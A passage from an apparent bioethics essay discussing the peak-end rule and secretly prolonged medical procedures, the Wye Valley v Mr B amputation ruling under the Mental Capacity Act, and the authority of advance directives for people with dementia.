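| Average over moments | 8 | 7 |
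| Peak-end score | 8 | 6.5 |

A doctor who wants to reduce pain should therefore stop after 60 seconds if she goes by the sum, and continue if she goes by the peak-end score. Even ten extra minutes at level 7 would lower the score to 7.5, while raising the sum from 480 to 4,680. Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that memory would follow the rule in such an extreme case, since they expect people to notice when an ordeal lasts much longer than anticipated.

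Psychologists often describe this as a difference between two selves. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* describes an experiencing self that feels things in real time and a remembering self that judges them afterwards based on a few moments. The terms are convenient, but both selves are the same patient, who has an interest in how the procedure feels and in how she will remember it.

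### The colonoscopy trial

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the idea on patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, often to look for cancer. The researchers approached 733 outpatients at a Toronto hospital in 1994 and 1995, and 682 agreed to take part. Staff opened a sealed envelope containing each patient's random assignment only once the tube was fully inserted, so they could not treat the two groups differently before then. For 345 patients, the doctor finished as usual. For the other 337, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute and filled in a questionnaire once any sedatives and painkillers had worn off.

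| | Usual ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The groups differed in final pain and in memory by more than chance would explain, but not in average pain or length. Average pain multiplied by length is just under 100 for both groups, so the trial does not show that the extended group suffered more in total. The procedures varied so much in length that a couple of added minutes were hard to detect. Each patient in the extended group probably did feel more pain than without the extra time, but three minutes at 1.7 add only about 5 to the total. The added pain was a much larger share of the total in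 the cold-water experiment.

The practical aim was to get people to come back, and the evidence that the extended ending did so is weak. Over a median of 5.3 years, the difference of five percentage points in return rates could easily have arisen by chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and abnormal findings. The odds of returning were then 41% higher with the extended ending (95% confidence interval 2% to 96%). The adjustment is reasonable, because the extended group happened to include fewer people who were likely to return anyway, but a result that depends on it needs repeating. Among the 426 patients with at most one of these three predictors of returning, 43% returned after the extended ending and 32% after the usual one. Among the rest, who had more reason to return, the figures were 72%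 and 71%.

All the patients gave written consent to take part, and the hospital's ethics committee approved the study. But nobody ever told the patients whether they were in the group whose procedure was extended. The staff stayed in position and acted as before so that patients would not notice the extra minutes, and the committee also approved using the pain ratings to distract them. The researchers had a reason for this secrecy, since patients who knew that the doctor was trying to improve their memories might have rated those memories differently. A clinic that used the method as routine care would not have that reason.

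### How well the result has held up

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from studies of many kinds of experience. Peak-end scores correlated strongly with later judgements (0.58), and the length of the experience had almost no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted the judgements about as well. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort followed average pain (a correlation of 0.56) more closely than the worst moment (0.44) or the last few minutes (0.33). This hardly changes the doctor's problem, because a mild ending lowers the average too.

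The case for adding milder pain depends on endings affecting how patients remember a procedure. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people exercised for two extra minutes at a lower workload after a normal exercise test. Their worst breathlessness accounted for 43% of the variation in what they recalled, and adding the final level explained no more of it. Scharbert et al. (2025) describe the evidence outside the laboratory for the peak-end rule, the idea that people remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end, as mixed. Some studies find an effect only of peaks or only of ends, and others find neither once they allow for the average. The rule may also weaken with time. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which it weakened between three and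 seven weeks after the event, and a patient may not have to decide about her next colonoscopy for years.

The best result for the method comes from cervical screening. In *Adding a nonpainful end to reduce pain recollection of Pap smear screening*, Yen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) randomised 266 women, some of whom had a modified test. According to *How to reduce pain recollection* (2023), a post on a headache clinic's site, the operator held the speculum still for 15 extra seconds in the modified test, behind a curtain and without the women's knowledge. Five minutes afterwards, these women recalled pain of 2.1 out of 10, against 3.1 for the others. A year later they still recalled less pain, and they were more willing to have further tests. Because the extra step did not hurt, the trial does not test whether adding pain is worthwhile. It also measured willingness rather than attendance.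 A larger trial, which WhichTrial lists as recruiting since March 2026, is meant to find out whether more women come for screening.

Results for cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bladder, are less clear. Hetou, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Modified Cystoscopy Technique*, gave preliminary figures for 54 patients. Those whose doctor left the instrument still for two more minutes rated their pain at 12.0 mm on average, compared with 17.2 mm for the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The published version (2021) covers 85 patients, and Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, counts it among the studies that support the method. Armitage also says that the extended ending significantly raised return rates in the colonoscopy trial, but doesn't mention that the increase was significant only after adjustment.

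### Experience or memory

In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether a surgeon who has finished a painful procedure should stop at once or prolong the pain while easing it off. He thinks she should stop, and reports that Kahneman could not bring himself to recommend the extra pain either. Broome's explanation is that pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and whenever it comes. Enjoyment, he says, is good because it is nice for the person having it. So if someone would rather leave a concert straight after the best piece, we accept her view that the remaining music, though pleasant, would spoil the evening. He thinks we are less willing to follow a person's own judgement of the whole experience when it involves pain.

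Broome compares this with the common view that we have a duty not to create someone whose life would be full of pain, but no duty to create someone who would have fun. He admits that the evidence suggests such an asymmetry can't be worked out coherently. Beardman (*The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, 2000) rejects his explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. Perrett (*Preferring more pain to less*, 1999) denies that the experiments raise any serious ethical dilemma.

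Even if Broome is right that all pain is bad, the surgeon may still be right to continue, because remembering a procedure and dreading the next one can also be unpleasant. In the worked example, the extra 30 seconds added 150 to the sum. If the milder memory spared the patient more than two and a half minutes of dread at level 1, she would suffer less overall, and a doctor who counted every moment would have to favour the longer procedure. The sum supports stopping only if we end the count when the patient leaves the room, or if a milder memory makes little difference to how she feels later. Neither the cold-water experiment nor the colonoscopy trial measured that difference.

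The argument for giving weight to memory is that patients live with it and base their next decision on it. Kahneman and colleagues add that we normally respect a choice more when the person has tried both options, as their students had. But the students' choice rested partly on false beliefs about what they had tried. We would have much more reason to respect the choice of someone who knew that the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and still preferred it. Memory also cannot be the only thing that counts, because then there would be nothing wrong with the ten extra minutes at level 7 as long as the patient remembered them favorably.

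Armitage considers whether the doctrine of double effect could excuse the added pain. The doctrine allows a doctor to cause a harm she foresees but does not intend, if the good cannot be achieved without it and is large enough. Armitage thinks the excuse fails partly because the doctor intends the prolonged pain as her means. That seems wrong, because the ending improves the memory by being mild, and a painless ending would improve it more. His stronger objection is that there are other ways to get people to return. One is to relieve the worst of the pain. If a painkiller brought the 60 seconds at level 8 down to level 6, the sum would fall to 360 and the peak-end score to 6, so the patient would be better off on both measures than with the extended ending.

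### Asking the patient first

When better pain relief is not available, the doctor can ask the patient before adding pain. Armitage argues that she must, because patients are likely to care about extra pain that has no immediate clinical benefit, and they cannot refuse it if they don't know about it. For the same reason, he denies that adding it secretly is a nudge, since a nudge leaves people free to choose otherwise. He worries that telling patients might destroy the effect, as telling people that a pill is a placebo might. Nobody has tested this with colonoscopies, but the cold-water experiment gives some reason to hope that the effect would survive. About half the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, and students' judgements of length had little to do with which trial they chose. Knowing why the doctor has added the time could still make a difference.

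Kahneman and colleagues expected few patients to agree to extra pain for a better memory, although most would choose the longer version after trying both. Patients therefore tend to favour less pain if asked beforehand and a better memory if asked afterwards. Those asked beforehand may also be guessing. In the colonoscopy trial, the extended ending affected return rates only among people having their first colonoscopy (42% against 32%), who had no earlier one to compare it with. Still, a doctor can tell them roughly how long the extra time will last, how much it usually hurts and how uncertain the benefit is.

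A woman of 50 whose father died of bowel cancer might have put off a colonoscopy for years because she is afraid of it, and know that she will put off the next one if this one goes badly. If the doctor offers to leave the tube still for up to three minutes at the end and she agrees, she is accepting a little more pain to make it more likely that she will return for a test she wants. The doctor is not being paternalistic, because the woman has consented. The extra minutes are unlikely to change whether any one person returns. Even among the patients least likely to return, Redelmeier and colleagues estimate one extra return for every nine treated.

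A 79-year-old man who has had several colonoscopies turns down the same offer. He has always come back when his doctor advised it, and this colonoscopy will probably be his last, so a milder memory would do little for him and he wants the tube out. If the doctor leaves it in anyway, she can cite his questionnaire to claim that she reduced his pain, but he asked her to reduce the pain he would feel during the procedure. He might refuse even if he expected to need another test, because he wants to decide whether to have it based on an accurate memory of this one.

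## A man who refused an amputation but could not legally decide

Two psychiatrists found Dax Cowart competent, and his doctors still treated him against his will. The reverse happened in September 2015, when an English judge found that Mr B, a man of 73, lacked the capacity to make decisions about his infected foot, but refused to let surgeons amputate it over his objection. The judge, Peter Jackson, decided *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (Jackson, 2015) in the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults who cannot decide for themselves. Without the operation, Mr B would soon die, quite possibly within days.

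Mr B had developed paranoid schizophrenia in his twenties and had heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary for many years. He said they had stopped him from thieving. His partner of 20 years died in 2000. He lived alone in a rather squalid upstairs flat, browsed charity shops in the mornings, and collected books, paintings, clocks and radios. His care coordinator called him "fiercely independent". In July 2014 he went into hospital with a diabetic ulcer on his foot and never went home. By the time of the hearing, the infection had reached the bone.

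### Capacity under the Mental Capacity Act

In English law, an adult with capacity may refuse any treatment, for any reason or none. Under section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult is presumed to have capacity until the evidence shows otherwise. Others must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to, and an unwise decision alone is not enough to show that they lack capacity.

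Under sections 2 and 3, someone lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves him unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use and weigh it, or communicate a decision. This test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a person might be able to decide where to live but not whether to have surgery.

Jackson found that Mr B failed this test. Mr B wrongly told him that the leg would get better if it was properly cared for and he was allowed to use it. Mr B had also told a representative of the Official Solicitor, who acted for him in court, that the Lord did not want him to have his leg taken off. He feared that the doctors could do anything once they had put him to sleep, and whenever anyone raised the treatment he became agitated and ended the conversation. Jackson relied as much on Mr B's mistaken belief about his leg as on the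 voices.

### Best interests from the patient's point of view

Whoever decides for a person without capacity must act in their best interests. Before the Act, the House of Lords treated this as largely a medical matter in a case about sterilising a woman with learning disabilities. It held that doctors acted in her best interests if a responsible body of medical opinion would support them. Series (2016), in *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*, remarks on how little the judges mentioned the woman's own perspective.

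Section 4 of the Act replaced this with a list of duties. St John's Chambers' *Best interests applications to the Court of Protection* (2018) quotes the opening rule that nobody may judge a person's best interests merely from his age, his appearance, or a condition that might lead to unjustified assumptions. The decision-maker must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, involve him as far as practicable, and consult those who care for him. She must not be motivated by a desire to bring about his death when deciding about life-sustaining treatment. She must also consider his past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence him if he had capacity, and anything else he would be likely to take into account. The Act does not rank these considerations.

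The Supreme Court first interpreted the Act in the case of David James, a professional musician of about 68 who had spent months on a ventilator and had severe brain damage. The hospital wanted permission to withhold three invasive treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. His family said he enjoyed their visits and would want to carry on. An independent specialist advised against continuing even the existing treatment because James would never function as a musician again, but later withdrew that advice.

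In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, Baroness Hale gave the Supreme Court's judgment and rejected two approaches taken in the Court of Appeal (Hale, 2013). That court had judged recovery by whether treatment could avert imminent death, and one of its judges had relied on what a reasonable person would choose. Hale held that recovery could mean returning to a quality of life that James himself would think worthwhile. Decision-makers had to consider his welfare in the widest sense, including its social and psychological sides, and try to put themselves in his place, because the purpose of the best-interests test was to consider matters from the patient's point of view.

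After *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), a doctor cannot show that treatment benefits a patient just by citing a measure that means nothing to him. But Hale did not make the patient's wishes decisive. "We cannot always have what we want," she wrote. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, the hospital won in the end. By the time the Court of Appeal heard the case, James had deteriorated so much that the treatments were no longer in his interests.

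### What the operation could offer Mr B

John Scurr, a consultant surgeon, testified that patients with similar medical profiles had come to terms with losing a limb after successful operations. The infection had confused some of them before surgery, and they accepted their condition once the leg had healed. This fits the evidence that people adapt to disability better than they expect, but there are reasons to doubt that it applied to Mr B. Scurr was describing people whose operations had succeeded. Mr B's religious beliefs were also decades older than his infection, which did not seem to Jackson to affect him unduly.

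Jackson accepted that Mr B might adapt, and counted this in favour of operating. He also counted the facts that death was avoidable and that Mr B had apparently found his life acceptable before he went into hospital. But the operation could not give him that life back. He would never live in his own home again, and would most likely go to a nursing home, which he did not want because his partner had died in one.

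Surgeons would have to sedate him to overcome his resistance and keep him sedated for some time afterwards. He would then have to cooperate with rehabilitation and take medicines of the kind he had been refusing. Jackson thought the missing foot would continually remind him that others had ignored his wishes and, he would believe, acted against the Lord's. Even if everything went well, he might be "rehabilitated only to die". One doctor's "very approximate guess" was that he might live for about three years, and recovery would take up a considerable part of that time.

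The day after the hearing, Jackson visited Mr B in hospital and talked to him for over an hour. Mr B said he wasn't afraid of dying, and that the angels had told him he was going to heaven. "It would be a better life than this," he said. He was therefore taking into account a life after death, which everyone else had left out of their calculations. He also said, "Even if I'm going to die, I don't want the operation."

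The hospital trust and the Official Solicitor both supported the amputation. So did Tyrone Glover, the psychiatrist who examined Mr B for the court, though only by a very fine margin. Glover honestly admitted in evidence that he did not know where the balance of welfare lay, and said he felt more comfortable morally supporting the continuation of life. That reason concerned his own comfort rather than Mr B's welfare.

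### The weight of his wishes

The trust argued that the views of a person without capacity deserve less weight in principle than those of a person with capacity. Jackson agreed only in the sense that a capable patient's refusal is decisive, so nobody has to work out his best interests. Once a court does have to work them out, there is "no theoretical limit" to how much or how little weight the person's wishes may have. Giving those wishes less weight automatically would be wrong in principle, because people with a mental disability care about their wishes and beliefs as much as anyone else, and perhaps more.

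Both the trust and the Official Solicitor accepted that someone with full capacity could reasonably refuse this operation. If the court overruled Mr B because he could not weigh the matter rationally, his disability would deprive him of a reasonable choice open to others. He may still have been wrong to refuse, but a judge who overrules him needs a better reason than his lack of capacity.

*Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests*, a 2016 article, criticises two earlier judges who held that the values of patients without capacity cannot be decisive. The judges feared that making those values decisive would replace best interests with substituted judgment, in which the decision-maker tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Jackson's approach seems to avoid this problem, because a man's wishes can be decisive in his own case without being decisive in every case.

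Jackson was sure it would not be in Mr B's best interests to take away what independence and dignity he had left, in exchange for a future he did not want. "There is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them," he wrote. If Mr B had changed his mind, the surgeons could still have operated.

### Whether the illness was speaking

The trust also argued that Mr B's wishes and religious beliefs should carry very little weight because they were closely connected with the cause of his incapacity. If a man refuses surgery because of voices caused by schizophrenia, his refusal seems to come more from the illness than from him, so accepting it seems less like respecting him. Most of us would readily treat a delirious patient who refused care because he thought his surgeons were assassins.

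Jackson answered that Mr B's beliefs had lasted so long that they were part of who he was. Thinking of him without them made no more sense than speaking of "an unmusical Mozart". He accepted that a person's wishes can sometimes be given less weight because of delusions, but not simply because the wishes are religious. A capable 20-year-old can refuse a blood transfusion on faith alone, and Jackson thought it could not be right to always overrule the religious wishes of an old man with schizophrenia.

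How long a belief has lasted cannot settle the matter by itself. A woman who has been severely depressed for thirty years may see the depression as something that happened to her and want to be rid of it. We also have to ask how well a belief fits with the rest of what the person cares about, and whether he would disown it if he could. Mr B's faith does well on both tests, but his belief that the leg would heal is a medical claim and has nothing to do with what he valued.

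The trust's objection would therefore succeed if his refusal depended on that mistake. His request that the staff just continue what they were doing suggests that it did. He also said he would refuse even if it meant dying, but that is not conclusive, because it is easier to accept death in the abstract if you expect to get better. Still, his reasons for refusing included his fear of the nursing home and his dislike of interference, neither of which depended on the voices or on a mistake about his leg. Series thinks the man's independence mattered even more to Jackson's decision than the man's faith did.

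In *East Lancashire Hospitals NHS Trust v PW* (2019), by contrast, the refusal did depend on a mistake. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Will, preferences, amputation* describes PW, a 60-year-old with paranoid schizophrenia and a diabetic infection in his foot. He strongly opposed amputation, partly because he had been through one before, but he did not want to die. He thought antibiotics would cure the foot, and had earlier said that his toes could grow back. The judge, Nathalie Lieven, gave his wishes considerable weight but authorised the operation, partly because he had a good chance of walking again. PW was mistaken about how to stay alive, so even a weak paternalist in Dworkin's sense could approve of overriding him.

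Ms AB's case, decided two months before Mr B's, is less clear. She was in her late sixties, with an ulcerated leg and severe depression. Gee (2016) reports in *Treatment in patients' best interests* that she had delusional beliefs about the staff and about her own power to treat the wound, and could not understand the danger she was in. Everyone involved expected an above-knee amputation to harm her mental state and her later quality of life, but the only alternative was death. Mr Justice Keehan authorised the amputation, and surgeons performed it. According to IBTimes UK, he was concerned "to say the least" about operating against her express wishes, and he banned reporting until after the operation in case she heard of the plan and became distressed.

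If AB objected because she thought she could heal herself, her refusal was like PW's. But depression can also make a person indifferent to whether she lives, and then even a sincere statement that she would rather die is weak evidence of what she values. Mr B's illness had not caused him undue distress in his ordinary life, which makes it easier to accept his refusal as his own.

A 2020 ruling is much harder to reconcile with the one in Mr B's case. AOL's *Doctors given go-ahead to amputate mentally ill man's foot* (2020) describes a man in his seventies with paranoid schizophrenia who said he would rather die than live without his foot. Mr Justice Mostyn found that he lacked capacity and authorised the amputation. He thought the man might accept the decision and have a peaceful and "relatively contented" life. Perhaps he did, but as with Cowart, being contented later would not show that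 he was wrong to refuse, unless he refused because he expected to be miserable.

In another case in 2015, Mostyn had called the Wye Valley judgment "eloquent, moving and lucid", and it had inspired him to meet the woman whose case he was deciding. Mr B's case is the exception among these amputation rulings. In Wheeler's *Sentiments*, a hospital's director of clinical law writes that judges generally accept that the benefits of amputation justify it when the patient will otherwise die.

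### The United Nations standard

The United Kingdom ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2009. Article 12, on equal recognition before the law, requires measures relating to legal capacity to respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". In General Comment No. 1 (2014), which Series quotes, the UN committee on the convention went further and rejected the best-interests standard for adults. The committee said decisions should follow the person's will and preferences, or the best interpretation of them when they are unclear.

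Mr B's wishes needed little interpretation because he had said the same thing for about a year. David James's family could have helped to interpret what he would have wanted. PW's case is harder because he wanted both to live and to keep his foot. The Mental Capacity Law and Policy post suggests that he preferred to avoid the operation but that his will was to survive, and that it was right to override the preference to fulfil the will. This argument works because PW had made clear that he did not want to die. A helper who appealed to a will that the patient had never expressed could justify almost anything, as could one who appealed to the ideal desires that some theories of well-being rely on.

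Some supporters of the UN standard think it is never right to override a person's authentic wishes. Series expects this to lead to long legal arguments about which wishes are authentic, and she cites Gooding's warning about "morally troubling dilemmas". The dispute over whether Mr B's wishes came from his illness would then continue in different terms.

The Law Commission, whose proposals became the Act, had already given several reasons for not relying entirely on what a patient would have chosen. That choice is often unclear, and past remarks are not decisions about the future. Past and present wishes can conflict. Some people have never had capacity, and others were notoriously bad judges of certain matters. These are good reasons to keep some protection against disastrous choices, but much weaker reasons to overrule someone like Mr B, whose wishes were plain and whose choice a capable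 person could reasonably have made.

### How much English law leaves to the judge

Series, a legal scholar at Cardiff, welcomes the attention Jackson paid to Mr B but denies that his judgment changed the law. Under the Act, judges still had wide discretion over how much weight to give a person's wishes. In an earlier case Jackson had described the balancing as "not mechanistic but intuitive", and Glover expected other psychiatrists to "splinter widely" over what was best for Mr B. A judge with different values could have gone through the same list and ordered the operation.

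Series describes three cases in which the court overrode people's wishes. It authorised removing a man with autism and mild learning disabilities from his mother's care into "independent living". It held that a young man with significant learning disabilities should stay in a psychiatric unit for up to 24 months, although this would make him unhappy and might not work. It also authorised forced entry to a woman's home and her sterilisation, because another pregnancy would put her health at serious risk. The judges gave reasons such as independence, better behaviour and the protection of life, but Series finds it often unclear why these outweighed the person's wishes when they might not have in other cases. She also notes that such cases often involve people with learning disabilities, and suggests that judges may see their wishes as less authentic.

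In 2015 the Law Commission proposed that decision-makers should start by assuming that a person's wishes determine his best interests, and depart from them only for good reason. Jackson rejected this in the Wye Valley judgment. He thought it would only lead to arguments about what counts as a good reason, and that applying the Act properly was enough. Mental Capacity Law and Policy replied in a comment on the judgment that, without any ranking of the factors in a best-interests decision, people applying the Act routinely undervalue what the person wants.

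Jackson was probably right that the arguments would continue, but Series sees an advantage in having them openly. The Act as it stood did not require a judge to explain specifically why she was departing from wishes she could ascertain. With a presumption in favour of those wishes, she would have to state what outweighed them, and others could challenge her reason.

Such a rule needs an exception for choices that nobody should have to carry out, and the wording of that exception matters. Ireland's 2015 Act requires decision-makers to give effect to a person's will and preferences as far as is practicable. The Australian Law Reform Commission would allow a representative to override them only where necessary to prevent harm. Mr B might well have won under the Irish rule, because respecting his refusal was practicable. Under the Australian proposal, a hospital could have argued that amputation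 was necessary to prevent his death.

These rules apply only to patients who lack capacity, so much still depends on the test for capacity. *Critical care and the law* discusses a 19-year-old in intensive care with an incurable degenerative disease, who did not believe she was dying and wanted to try an experimental treatment. In 2023 the Court of Protection declared that she lacked capacity. She died soon afterwards, and her family challenged the declaration in the Court of Appeal, which ruled on the test in 2024. Someone in her position who has capacity can refuse any treatment, even if her doctors think she is badly mistaken. If she lacks capacity, a judge has to decide how much weight to give her wishes, unless she has already made a valid advance decision to refuse the treatment.

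## A contented person with dementia and the wishes she held before

An advance directive is a set of instructions that someone writes while she has mental capacity, for her medical care if she loses it. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* that lawyers first developed these documents for conditions such as permanent unconsciousness, in which a patient cannot have new interests that conflict with her old ones. A person with dementia, however, may be awake, fond of the people around her and content with her days, but not remember what she wrote.

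In 1991 Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom he thought one of the happiest people he had ever known. She ate heartily and spent hours gazing happily at the same magazines, according to Shelton and Geppert (2024) in *Advance directives in dementia care*. Two years later the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used her story in his book *Life's Dominion*. He asked readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing everything except palliative treatment if she developed dementia (Bae, 2018, *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*). If she then caught pneumonia, her doctor would have to decide whether to give her antibiotics that would easily cure it.

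### Ronald Dworkin's defence of the earlier refusal

Dworkin distinguished experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests concern how a person's life feels to her, and include enjoying her food and not being bored. Her critical interests come from her judgements about what makes her life good, and might include doing honest work or seeing her children prosper. An experiential interest in something lapses once she can no longer enjoy it. Giving an old woman the dolls she loved at six does her no good if they now bore her. But a critical interest can persist. In Jaworska's example, a sailor cares about preserving his beautiful wooden boat, and on Dworkin's view it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead.

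Dworkin assumed that someone in Margo's state can form only experiential interests. He thought her old critical interests were still hers, because she never gave them up, and that they mattered more than her enjoyment of the magazines. He compared the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which affects how good the whole play is. If Margo judged, while she still could, that a period of dementia would spoil her life, on his view letting her die of pneumonia would both respect her autonomy and be best for her.

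The argument about autonomy comes from Dworkin's *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986). Mill's argument that people know their own good best gives little support to Margo's directive, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. Dworkin argued instead for letting people decide because autonomy lets each of us shape a life according to our own values. Someone with serious dementia has lost the general ability to do this, so her present choices have no claim to respect as exercises of autonomy. But Margo was still shaping her life when she wrote the directive, and Dworkin thought the directive kept its authority, a principle he called precedent autonomy.

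Dworkin's main example is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood. If the man needs a transfusion and pleads for it while in his right mind, Dworkin would give it to him, even if the man is sure to be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has deranged the man and he demands blood, but he will recover and be appalled, Dworkin would withhold it. Dworkin concludes that the decision depends on whether the man changed his mind while he was still able to, and that the man's later regret matters only as a sign that he had not.

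We could agree with Dworkin about both men and still treat Margo. The competent man's case shows that future regret is not enough to override a plea. The deranged man's case combines derangement with future regret, so it cannot show that derangement would be enough without the regret. Margo will never recover, so she will never be appalled that somebody gave her antibiotics.

Dworkin admitted that his view was austere, since it implies that a demented patient's right to autonomy requires us to refuse her treatment even if she pleads for it. He wrote that we might be unable to refuse her, or might have other good reasons to treat her, but that we would be violating her autonomy. He also limited precedent autonomy to decisions the patient actually made with her present circumstances in mind. A family cannot invoke it by saying that their father loved sport and would have hated to live like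 this, although that may bear on what is best for him.

### The interests she has now

In 1986, the American law professor Rebecca Dresser argued that whoever decides for a patient can affect only the patient's present and future. It may be sad that Margo's life did not end as she wanted, but her doctor cannot now change the years in which she wanted that. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argued that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Dresser's *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) adds that we have moral and legal duties to protect the interests of people living with disabilities, such as Margo.

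Some people who focus on present interests go further. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes the claim that it is "nonsense" to suppose that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients. That seems too strong, because if carers dressed Margo up as a joke and she enjoyed the attention, most of us would still think they had done something bad to her. We can think this without concluding that her dignity outweighs her survival.

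Dresser also doubts that people know enough when they write directives. In the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser: Complete Autonomy Not the Solution for Dementia Patients*, she points out that many directives are brief and offer no specific advice, and that the people writing them may not foresee how they would experience dementia. The healthy people who badly underestimated the mood of dialysis patients made a similar mistake. In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Emily Walsh calls dementia a transformative experience, meaning that it changes the standards by which a person judges it, as becoming a parent can. She thinks preferences formed after the onset of dementia are legitimate and should carry weight.

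Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, answer that many people with dementia are not happy, and that someone who has watched a parent live with it has a fair idea of what to expect. They add that some people object to the condition itself, however it feels. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh writes that, for him, the prospect of being happy with the Teletubbies would be the culmination of the horror. Learning that he would be happier than he expected would not change his mind because, like the contented colostomy patients, he cares about more than how he would feel.

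Dresser's 1986 paper also drew on the theory that a person survives only if enough of her psychology does. On this theory, if Margo's memories and character have gone, the woman who signed the directive no longer exists, and she had no right to decide for the woman who now looks at the magazines. Dworkin conceded that much of his argument would fail if this were true. Wijsbek and Nys think the human being continues, since otherwise a new one would come into existence whenever dementia destroyed a person's mind. That seems right, and it fits how families behave, as when a daughter visits Margo and thinks she is visiting her mother.

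### What she still values

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska objects that Dworkin conflated the ability to hold genuine values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease can badly damage the second ability while leaving much of the first. A woman with failing short-term memory may be too confused to arrange a family visit but still care deeply about her family, and somebody else can arrange the visit for her. Jaworska therefore argues that carers should go by a patient's current values as long as she still has the capacity to value.

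Suppose this woman once valued her independence above everything else and signed a directive refusing to have her life prolonged if she developed dementia. She no longer cares about independence, but her attachment to her family gives her a strong reason to go on living. Dworkin would follow the directive because the woman can no longer run her life by her own values. Jaworska thinks the woman has lost only the ability to carry out her values, which a helper can supply.

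It is unclear whether Jaworska's threshold protects Margo. It does if the people she meets matter to her, but it may not if she merely likes having them around. Seana Shiffrin sets a lower threshold: anyone who can still make choices and exercise a will has a claim to have others heed them. A defender of Dworkin can reply that choosing between two magazines is much less important than deciding what one's life is about.

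Jaworska later argued that even when a patient has lost the capacity to value, her present interests should sometimes override her earlier wishes. Jeff McMahan had sided with the earlier self because her interests belong to the longer and more unified part of the life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska replies that a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, while the patient's survival is at stake now. An earlier wish to die should be even easier to override if it was mild and came from not wanting to complicate relations with relatives the patient hardly cared about.

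### Whether death could be good for her

Jaworska still allows a patient's earlier values to determine what is good for her at some stage of the disease, but Jennifer Hawkins does not. In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (2014), Hawkins imagines Rupina, who knew that some people with dementia are happy but refused treatment in an advance directive because she disliked the thought of her life ending that way. Rupina is now in the middle stage of Alzheimer's. She is mostly content, cares about many things, and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Then she gets pneumonia. Hawkins asks only what would be good for Rupina, and takes no position on whether her doctors should follow the directive.

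She argues that whatever is good for someone must be good for them at some time. Something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if they respond positively to it then, or would if they were aware of it. The response may be a pleasant feeling or a favourable judgement, depending on one's theory of well-being. Rupina will not respond in either way to a decision to let her die, so dying is not good for her, whatever she used to want.

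Unlike Railton, Hawkins asks how Rupina would respond as she is, with all her limitations. A helper therefore cannot argue that an improved Rupina would welcome death. Something Rupina dislikes can still be good for her because of what it leads to, just as broccoli is good for a child who hates it but likes turning cartwheels, which she needs to be healthy to do. An early death might be the right choice if it would spare Rupina later suffering, but she is likely to go on enjoying her life for some time. Her old desires matter only because they help predict how she would respond now. A former music teacher may not remember that she played, and may never look for a piano. But if she finds playing deeply satisfying when someone sits her down at one, it is good for her because of how she responds now.

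In another of Hawkins's examples, Fariya gives up poetry to become a critic, and publishing her old poems would do her no good. A follower of Dworkin can reply that Fariya changed her mind about what she valued, whereas Rupina lost what she valued through disease. Den Hartogh makes the same point when he denies that dementia is a conversion. Hawkins answers that if someone can no longer find any value in a thing, the reason for the change is irrelevant to her good. This is plausible for Rupina but harder to accept when a helper has deliberately changed someone to make her content. Den Hartogh's distinction may still affect who has the authority to decide, a question Hawkins leaves open.

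One could also claim that a well-shaped life is good for someone without being good for her at any particular time. Hawkins finds such timeless goods so odd that she thinks we should accept them only as a last resort. Some philosophers use the idea to explain how death can be bad for the person who dies, but she sees no need for it to explain goods within a life. Anyone who thinks that preserving the boat benefits the dead sailor will reject her principle, because the dead cannot respond to anything. Still, her argument makes it hard for a doctor who lets Rupina die to claim that he is doing her good, and he would do better to say that he is obeying her.

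### Which part of her life counts

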